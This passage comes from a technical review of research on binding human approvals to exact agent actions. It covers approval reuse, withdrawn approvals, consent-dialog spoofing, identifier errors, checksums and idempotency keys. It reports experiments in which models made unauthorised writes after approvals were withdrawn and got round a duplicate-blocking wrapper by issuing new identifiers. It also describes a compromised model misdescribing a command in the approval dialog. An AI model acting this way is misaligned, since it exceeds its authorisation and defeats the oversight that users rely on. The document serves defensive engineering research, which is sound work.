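In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses an approval for ticket 42 to change ticket 99. The approval is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it. Ticket 99 exists and may not have changed since the agent read it. A service that checks only whether the agent has a live approval will accept the request. A binding check compares the approved target with the requested one and rejects the request because they differ.

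The error in the other example is harder to catch. A ticket is at version 7 when it receives approval 3. An edit raises it to version 8, and it then receives approval 4. The approver withdraws approval 4, but approval 3 remains in force. The policy accepts an approval only for the version that received it, but the agent presents the permission from approval 3 with the version evidence from approval 4.

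| What the agent presents | Is the permission live? | Does the version evidence match the current version, 8? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| The permission from 3 with the version evidence from 4 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Separate checks accept the mixture in the last row. One finds a live permission, the other finds current version evidence, and both pieces are authentic. Yet no live approval applies to version 8. The difference lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let J stand for a justification and s for a kind of evidence that the policy requires. Commit-time authorization demands that

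∃J ∀s: J's evidence of kind s is valid,

meaning that a single justification passes every test. Separate checks establish only that

∀s ∃J: J's evidence of kind s is valid,

meaning that each test finds some justification that passes it.

CommitGate, the program that implements the rule, prevents the mixture by labelling each piece of evidence with the identifier of its justification and rejecting any bundle whose labels differ. If approval 4 were still live, CommitGate would reject the mixture but accept approval 4's own evidence, so the agent would lose nothing. Such mixtures appear only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in any of the 17 advisories.

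### Making the check part of the change

CommitGate selects a complete justification from those available. That decision is provisional, because the approver may withdraw the approval before the request reaches the service. The service must therefore check the approval again in the same atomic step as the change, as it does with a conditional operation.

Binding an approval to the exact action is difficult when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the tickets. Santos-Grueiro tested that arrangement in 300 runs, in which the ticket stayed at version 7 while its approval changed. The HTTP `If-Match` condition let the write through after the approval was withdrawn, because it compares only the ticket's version. Rereading the approval just before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed those made after the reread.

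CommitGate closes this gap with a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use signed permission for one exact change. The approval service issues the reservation only while the approval is live, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write. But a reservation stays valid even if the approver then withdraws the approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service would still accept the reservation until the end of tick 12. A shorter lifetime reduces this exposure, but more reservations then expire before the agent can use them.

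Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that in a model of the system every change has a complete and valid justification when the service makes it. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected change goes through the service's check, and the check and the change form one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters and accepts each kind of evidence only from an issuer entitled to give it.
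- For the result about versions, the issuers are honest and never use the identifier of a justification twice.
- For reservations, the clocks of the two services differ by no more than a known amount.

Two of the conditions concern reuse. An issuer must never give two justifications the same identifier, because the labels in a mixed bundle would then match and the bundle would pass. A resource must also never return to an earlier version number, so the model doesn't cover the ABA problem. An old approval for version 7 of ticket 42 could pass on a replacement ticket with the same number and version, unless the policy also requires a unique ID. The proofs don't show that the Python services follow the model, and they don't cover crash recovery.

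### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or could look up the current status with a tool. The table counts tasks that the agent completed by making an unauthorised change when the service had no protection.

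| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks blocked many of its runs, so its results come from a selected subset. The column without a signal doesn't measure carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have discovered the change by rereading the data, but GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes and Gemma made 13.

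A notice worked much better than a status tool, mainly because most of the models seldom used the tool. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A notice has to arrive before the model sends the write, however. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the write together with the preparatory request, so no notice could reach it in time.

A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix real past bugs in a Python library and publish the result. The owner withdrew an agent's approval to publish to production after the agent had read it. When the service checked only the state of the code repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made all 12 of the production writes whose approval had been withdrawn, and every published change passed its tests. The instructions named a status command, but none of these agents ran it before first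 trying to publish.

With the approval check in place, the service accepted all 12 writes in runs without a withdrawal and none of the writes whose approval had been revoked. After an unannounced withdrawal, the three models published to a separately approved staging site in 11 runs and stopped in one, as their instructions allowed. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence either way.

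The agent framework LangChain lets a developer pause a tool call until a person approves it. LangChain matches each approval to a waiting call by position in a list and doesn't recheck the approval policy or the ticket when the tool runs. In the tests, the owner changed something during the pause, and the unmodified framework carried out all 28 waiting writes without valid authority. The protected version refused all 28. No model could have prevented these errors, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

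These refusals follow almost directly from the design, since the service applies the same rule the researcher used to label the writes. The runs do show that an unprotected agent can finish its task and still act without permission, which standard agent tests may not detect. In three retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made unauthorised changes in every unprotected run with a late withdrawal, and the official scorer gave full marks because it compares only the final database.

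In a small scripted test in Chrome, which comes close to identifier reuse, an element on the page came to refer to a different account. Without protection, the program changed the wrong account and the page displayed "Change saved", much as `kill` returns zero after stopping the wrong process. The protected version did not make the change.

CommitGate's first check took on average between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same evidence. The whole path, including issuing and using a reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both figures are negligible compared with the seconds a model needs to write a command.

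### Between the approved action and the executed one

Even if nobody withdraws an approval, the software may change the action before executing it. A program often saves the approved action to disk, then later loads it and rebuilds the command from the saved copy. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in published agent software. Its main example is Lobster, a program for running workflows. In one mode, Lobster checks a workflow file, then reads it again before sending a command to the shell. If another program replaces the file between the check and the second read, Lobster executes the replacement under the old approval.

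Their analysis traces the action from the approval screen to the final operation to find which copy of the action's fields the program uses. A repair is sufficient if the program uses a protected copy of the fields it checked, or if it checks all the relevant fields in the same indivisible step as the action. Checking the right fields isn't enough if the program then reads them again from somewhere else.

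To test the method, the researchers combined four approval software designs with seven possible repairs and predicted the result of each combination in advance. All 28 predictions were correct. Simpler rules, such as accepting any repair that protects the first point of change, got between 16 and 20 right. The researchers wrote the four designs themselves, so the 28 cases test the method's logic and are not a sample of 28 programs.

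They also installed repairs in five released packages. The repairs prevented all 60 attempts to execute something outside the approval, refusing 55 and executing the original action instead in the other 5. The 60 attempts covered only 12 distinct changes, each tried five times. In one package, PromptSpeak, a weaker repair tied the approval to the target but not to the content, and altered content got through in all five attempts. In another package, a signature prevented changes to the approved action, but the same signed approval could still authorise the action a second time.

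The person giving the approval may also have seen a false description. In many coding agents, the model writes the summary that appears in the approval dialog, so an attacker who controls the model can describe a harmless edit while a different command waits to run. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines *consent integrity* by four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent produces the description from the actual command.
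2. The description includes everything relevant to security, such as network access or irreversible deletion.
3. The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it.
4. The approval permits that exact action and no other.

For the last condition, Weng's prototype computes a hash of the approved command and blocks any command with a different hash. It blocked all three substitutions in a small test. Weng assumes the protected dialog and the interception that would force every action through it, but the prototype doesn't implement either.

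A hash of the command doesn't tie an approval to one target if the command contains a reusable identifier. Suppose the agent asks at 9:20 for permission to run `kill 4182`, when 4182 is the development server's process ID. The server crashes at 9:30, the database is assigned the same ID at 9:40, and the developer clicks "approve" at 9:45. The command hasn't changed, so the hash matches and the runtime stops the database. The approval has to identify the process as well as the command. The runtime could show the developer the job's label and start time, store them with the approval, and send the signal through the pidfd it has held since the job was launched.

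*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* generalises this point. An approved request can have a wider effect later if, for instance, a mailing list gains members or a database query matches more rows. The paper's EffectGuard system first works out what a request would do, without carrying it out, and asks the user to approve that result. Immediately before execution, it checks that the effect is still within what the user approved. Across 1,377 model-written requests for simulated services, approvals tied to a tool, a session or the arguments led to unsafe wider effects in 7.8% of cases, while EffectGuard allowed none. The percentage depends heavily on how the services work, since those that accepted changeable references produced many more opportunities for error than those that required concrete ones.

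### What exact binding costs

A stricter link between approval and action stops more harmless work. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that can require every detail of an action to match a list the user has approved. This setting, the strictest, reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison of 864 runs, a looser setting allowed nine or ten more completions, and the researchers observed no unsafe effects.

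How often a service refuses approved actions depends largely on what the policy counts as a relevant change. In the LangChain tests, an approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field that the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. All five models also sent two approved writes to the same ticket in one message. The first write raised the version number, so the service refused the second. When 16 programs tried to change one ticket at the same moment, only one succeeded. Narrower evidence avoids some of these refusals. In another test, checking only the facts behind each change let all nine harmless cases through, while checking a counter shared by the whole service blocked all nine.

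Constant requests for approval are another drawback. If a command uses a tool on a trusted list, Weng's prototype allows it without asking. In a test of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, it allowed 10.0% without asking, all through trusted tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. People who see a warning for nearly every command will probably stop reading the warnings. A longer list would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through.

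The services also need changes. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain integration needed only 187 lines of code, but the ticket service had to support the final check. A company can't add that check to a payment provider it doesn't control. AID-Guard relies on the provider to enforce a version condition where one matters. For safe retries, the provider must either make the change and record the authorisation in one transaction, or recognise a repeated request and return the original result. If the provider can do neither, AID-Guard won't repeat a request whose outcome is unknown. Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a request that AID-Guard has already submitted.

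The most harmful errors may come from conditions missing from the policy. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a system that ties a single-use permission to an exact action and to the state that justified it. The system let through none of 4,403 invalid actions in Shu's own test of changing conditions. On another research group's test suite, it let through 25% of 2,560 attacks, because those attacks violated conditions that it didn't represent. Shu's reconstruction of a system like CommitGate let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different final check, so the figure isn't a fair measure of CommitGate. It does show how much a system's ability to block attacks depends on its list of conditions.

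The 17 advisories point to the same weakness. For 14 of them, the missing fact is one that every commit-time policy must include. The other three involve a rewritten script, a changed PATH and a redirected directory. In each, the approved text stayed the same but what it referred to changed. Commit-time authorization would have prevented these three only if a developer had thought to include, respectively, the script's digest, the program the name resolved to, or the directory the link pointed to.

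An approved command can have effects that the request doesn't show. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer who approves `git commit -m "wip"` in a project where Git automatically runs a script before each commit. That script can add files the developer never meant to include, even though the agent runs exactly the approved command. Checking the command and its arguments doesn't reveal the problem, because the extra work happens in a process that the command starts.

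Approving each exact action also doesn't prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns tasks in which each step is permissible but the last one completes something the user has forbidden. For example, an agent might be allowed to copy customer records into a report and to email reports to a supplier, even though the user has forbidden it to send customer data outside the company. To catch the second step, the runtime needs a record of what went into the report.

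## How reliably models carry identifiers

Suppose a runtime labels the development server `job-k7f2` and will stop only that server when it receives this label. The model still has to write `job-k7f2`, perhaps hours after it first appeared in the transcript. It can get a character wrong, make up a label that no tool issued, or correctly copy the label of another job. The runtime can catch most miscopied and invented labels by checking that the label exists, but a label copied from another job will pass this check.

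### Copying a string and finding the right one

Current models copy random text very well. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 random letters, and the models made almost no errors. A UUID, the 128-bit identifier that many services use, has only 32 hexadecimal digits, so its length alone shouldn't cause many errors.

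The same models sometimes failed badly on long runs of a single letter, stopping early or writing far too many. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that models copied a string less accurately when it contained more exact repetitions. They think models copy by finding an earlier passage that resembles what they have just written, then writing what came next in that passage. When several passages look alike, the model may continue from the wrong one.

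Identifiers in a transcript could cause the same confusion. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that agents see in tool interfaces, including ticket numbers from a counter and UUIDv7s, which begin with the time of creation. The first eight digits of a UUIDv7 change only about every 65 seconds, so records that a script creates in one batch usually share them. After writing those eight digits, a model could continue with the ending of another record's ID. This is an inference, because both copying studies gave the model a single string to repeat, whereas an agent has to find the right identifier among many.

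Small models make mistakes even with short values, such as the version numbers that Phi-4-mini often got wrong in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

### Identifiers that no tool issued

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. The bonding station's identifier in the database was `S4`, but the model, Qwen3-32B, used `BOND-1` in its query. The query returned no records, and the agent reported that the station had no quality problems, although it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

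In a test of 72 questions, the model invented 31 identifiers when the tool accepted any text. When the tool listed the valid values, the model invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly. The free-text field gave the model nothing to copy, so the 31 errors were guesses rather than copying mistakes. The paper also reports 27 empty results, which its text includes among the inventions but its table lists separately. Listing the valid values is practical for six stations but not for a hundred thousand customers.

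Models seem prone to guessing short codes that look meaningful. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) reports that the share of usable language codes ranged from 11.5% to 74.5% across models. For the language Komi-Zyrian, models tried `kv`, `kom`, `kz` and several others before arriving at `kpv`.

Coding agents often invent file paths too. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent, most of them unsuccessful. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were based on a false assumption about the environment, and 43% of those concerned files or directories. The count covers only calls that could not run as intended, so it leaves out edits to the wrong existing file.

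Shan and colleagues' program checks whether the files and names in a call exist before the call runs, and reports any that are missing to the agent. With this information, agents corrected 95.0% of the faulty calls in a controlled test and 97.8% in live runs. An invented identifier does little harm if the tool reports that it doesn't exist. In the factory example, the tool instead returned an empty result, which the agent mistook for good news.

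A runtime can also check where an identifier came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure that searches the user's messages and earlier tool results for an exact match. If it can't establish the source of a value that determines what a call may affect, it treats the value as untrusted. The procedure is part of a security system, but it could also catch many invented or miscopied IDs. It would still accept the process number 4182 after it had been reassigned to another process, because that number appears in an earlier result.

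### Short labels or long ones

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) advises developers to avoid showing models technical identifiers such as UUIDs where possible. Anthropic says that replacing them with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from 0, "significantly improves Claude's precision in retrieval tasks". The guidance gives no figures for this improvement, and the claim is about finding information, not changing or deleting it.

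Numbering each new list from 0 can bring back identifier reuse. Suppose an agent searches for unused storage volumes and gets a list numbered 0 to 4. It decides to delete number 3 but runs another search first. The new list also starts at 0, so "delete number 3" may now refer to a different volume. This reuse can happen within seconds, whereas Linux usually takes minutes or hours to reuse a process number. Meaningful names have a similar weakness, because a new file can take an old file's name.

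Long random IDs avoid reuse, but they give the model more characters to get wrong. They also make review harder, since a person reading the transcript can't tell from a UUID that the agent is about to delete the production volume.

A handle table avoids most of this conflict by pairing a short label with the service's long ID, as long as the runtime never reassigns a label. For the numbered search results, the second list would continue at 5 instead of restarting at 0. An item that appears in both lists should keep its original number.

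### How to make a copying error fail

A runtime can choose labels so that a miscopied one almost never belongs to another object. Suppose a session has 20 open jobs. Let e be the probability that the model damages a label, and h the probability that the damaged label belongs to another open job. Each call then reaches the wrong job with probability

e × h,

and the runtime refuses it with probability e × (1 − h).

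If the jobs have the numbers 1 to 20 and the model writes another number in that range, h is 1. Now suppose each label consists of four random characters from an alphabet of 31, made up of the digits and lowercase letters without 0, 1, i, l and o, which are easy to confuse. There are 31^4 = 923,521 such labels, and 19 of them belong to the other open jobs. If an error is equally likely to produce any other label,

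h = 19 / 923,520, or about 1 in 48,600.

| Labels for 20 open jobs | Possible labels | Chance that a random wrong label belongs to another open job |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 1 to 20 | 20 | Certain |
| Two random digits | 100 | 19% |
| Four random characters from an alphabet of 31 | 923,521 | 1 in 48,600 |
| Random UUIDs | About 5 × 10^36 | About 1 in 3 × 10^35 |

If the model miscopies 1% of labels, 1 call in 100 reaches a wrong target when jobs are numbered, compared with about 1 in 4.9 million when they have random four-character labels. Even if the model miscopied the random labels five times as often, the rate would be only about 1 in a million. The spacing between valid labels therefore matters much more than a moderate difference in copying accuracy.

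Real errors are not spread evenly over all possible labels. A model is more likely to change one character than all four, and two random labels may happen to differ in only one. A *checksum*, an extra character that the runtime calculates from the others, prevents such an error from reaching another job. Give the 31 characters the values 0 to 30, in the order 2 to 9 and then a to z. For a label whose characters have the values x1 to x4, the value of the check character is

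c = (x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 + 4·x4) mod 31,

where "mod 31" means the remainder after division by 31. The characters of `k7f2` have the values 17, 5, 13 and 0, so the sum is 17 + 10 + 39 + 0 = 66. The remainder is 4, which stands for the character 6, and the full label is `job-k7f26`.

If the model writes `job-k7p26`, the sum becomes 87 and the remainder 25, which stands for u. The label ends in 6, so the runtime rejects it. Because 31 is prime, this check detects every change to a single character and every swap of two different characters. About one in 31 larger errors passes the checksum, but the resulting label would still have to match an open job.

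The runtime must refuse the damaged label instead of choosing the closest valid one. Some agent software corrects errors in other parts of a call. According to the July 2026 essay *better models worse tools*, Claude Code's client repairs many malformed tool calls, mostly without reporting it. Such repairs are useful for a misspelled parameter name but dangerous for the label of something the agent is trying to delete.

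A refused tool call does not necessarily make a model much less likely to complete its task. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, found no significant correlation between how often a model's tool calls failed and how often it completed its tasks. Error messages may have helped the models adjust.

A checksum can't detect a wrong label that has been copied correctly. A descriptive label such as `dev-server-k7f26` gives some protection, because the runtime can reject `test-runner-k7f26` when the description doesn't match the code after it. But if the model has completely confused the two jobs, it will copy the whole wrong label, and the description will help only if a person reads the request before the runtime carries it out.

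### One operation under several identifiers

With identifier reuse, one identifier refers to two objects at different times. The reverse problem occurs when one intended operation reaches a service under two identifiers. Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer 500 dollars, and the bank makes the transfer but its reply gets lost. If the agent sends the request again with a new identifier, the bank can't tell whether this is a retry or a second transfer.

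An *idempotency key* lets the service recognise a retry. It works as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the client chooses a unique key for the operation and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The service carries out the operation and stores the key with the result in the same indivisible step.
4. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without repeating the operation.
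5. If the key arrives with different arguments, the service returns an error.

Like a unique ID, a key can stop a repeated request to delete `nightly-report` from deleting a colleague's new job of the same name. The service finds the key from the first request and returns the earlier result without looking up the name again. This protection lasts only as long as the service stores the key.

The client has to use the same key for every attempt, which models don't do reliably. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write code to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. Sometimes a block of code fails after some of its changes have taken effect, and the agent rewrites the block and runs it again. The paper estimates that 24.6% of such recoveries left harm behind. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 duplicated something, such as an order.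 Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes involved models from 2026, so the rate may differ for current models.

In a pilot with 17 episodes and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, a wrapper required an identifier for each operation and returned the stored result if the identifier recurred. The model called the apps directly in 503 of 823 write requests. Most of those calls failed, and only 11 of the 80 successful writes bypassed the wrapper. Blocking direct writes reduced bypasses to 0 of 184.

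However, harmful recoveries rose from 5 to 7 of the 17 episodes. That difference is too small to show that blocking made things worse, but the wrapper didn't solve the problem, because the model gave repeated work new identifiers and the wrapper treated it as new. In another version of the test, the wrapper reported a conflict three times when the model repeated finished work, and each time the model got around it with a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also cite an experiment by other researchers in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

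The runtime could instead derive the key from the content of the call, so that two identical calls get the same key. In Trofimov and Novikov's recordings, such a key would have caught all the damaging writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared the calls. However, it would also have treated necessary writes as repeats in 30 episodes. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. A content key also doesn't help when the agent places a wrong order for the first time.

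### Tying the key to the user's decision

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe CapLease, a system that derives the key from a record of what the user approved. To measure how often agents repeat requests, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions whose outcome was uncertain. In 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart.

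These rates apply only after something has gone wrong. A repeated request can also be sensible, since the original transfer may have failed. But if an approval system issues a new single-use token for each request, the user's single approval can authorize two transfers, even though each token works only once.

CapLease keeps one permanent record for each combination of a user's confirmation and an exact action. If the agent asks again in different words, CapLease finds the existing record instead of creating another. The record tracks whether the approval is available, in use or used up. CapLease calculates the idempotency key from the record's number, the tool and a counter for approvals that allow several uses. Because the model never chooses the key, rewording the request can't change it. A user who wants to send $500 twice has to confirm twice, or approve two uses at the start.

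Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects when the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates returned when the service ignored it. An ordinary record on a server worked as well as CapLease's signed tokens, so the protection comes from the permanent record rather than the tokens.

The system also has to recognise when two calls have the same effect. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool lowered the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules didn't merge any of another 324 pairs whose effects differed.

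### How a duplicate can lead to a wrong deletion

A duplicate may look harmless at first, particularly if it costs little to keep. Consider an agent that sets up storage for a shop's orders:

- At 10:00 it asks the hosting service to create a volume called `orders-data`. The service creates `vol-a31`, but the reply gets lost.
- At 10:01 the agent tries again with a new key. The service creates `vol-c90`, also called `orders-data`, and returns its ID.
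- At 10:05 the shop's application looks up the volume by name, finds `vol-a31` first, and starts saving orders there.
- A week later, someone asks the agent to remove unused volumes. It finds two called `orders-data`. Its transcript mentions only `vol-c90`, so it concludes that `vol-a31` is the leftover and deletes it, along with a week of orders.

Both IDs are unique, and neither has been reused for another volume. A check of the ID at the moment of deletion would pass, and so would a check for approval to delete `vol-a31` specifically. If both requests had used the same idempotency key, the service would not have created the second volume. Once both volumes exist, the agent needs to find out which one the application uses.

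This example is hypothetical, and Trofimov and Novikov report no case in which an agent deleted the wrong duplicate. They did find recoveries that destroyed unrelated data, including three in which the agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before its run began.

### What summaries and restored sessions lose

A summary can preserve every identifier and still omit a fact that the agent needs to choose between them. In the storage example, a summary might include "created volume `vol-c90` for orders" but leave out the earlier request that received no reply. The agent would then have no reason to suspect that the other volume was in use.

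*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loss with records of permissions. Suppose a company lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes this permission to Agent 2. In a second version, the company has also given Agent 2 permission directly. Agent 2 may export data in both versions, but if the company then withdraws Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 keeps its own only in the second. The summary "Agent 2 may export data" is accurate in both versions before the withdrawal, but it omits the source of the permission, which is needed to decide whether Agent 2 may still export data afterward.

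The researchers built pairs of such histories and counted a pair as correct only if the model decided both cases correctly. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. With an extract of at most 256 tokens, it got none right. The two histories in each pair produced the same extract, so no model could have told them apart. A program wrote the extracts, so this result doesn't measure how well models summarise.

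In a separate test, models kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived. Qwen3.6 then got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61. With an exact list of the current permissions, Qwen3.6 got 94 and Gemma 4 got 88. The exact list always fitted within the same limit, so the limit doesn't explain the difference. Some notes included a permission but left out the earlier one it depended on. The test didn't involve process numbers or volume IDs, but a model's notes about those could leave out the same kind of dependency.

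A runtime can avoid relying on such notes by storing labels, unique IDs and unfinished operations in its own records, then adding a current list to the conversation after each summary. It should save an idempotency key to disk before sending the request. If the key exists only in the transcript, a summary may drop it, and a session restored from a checkpoint made before the request won't contain it. The agent may then repeat the operation under a new key.
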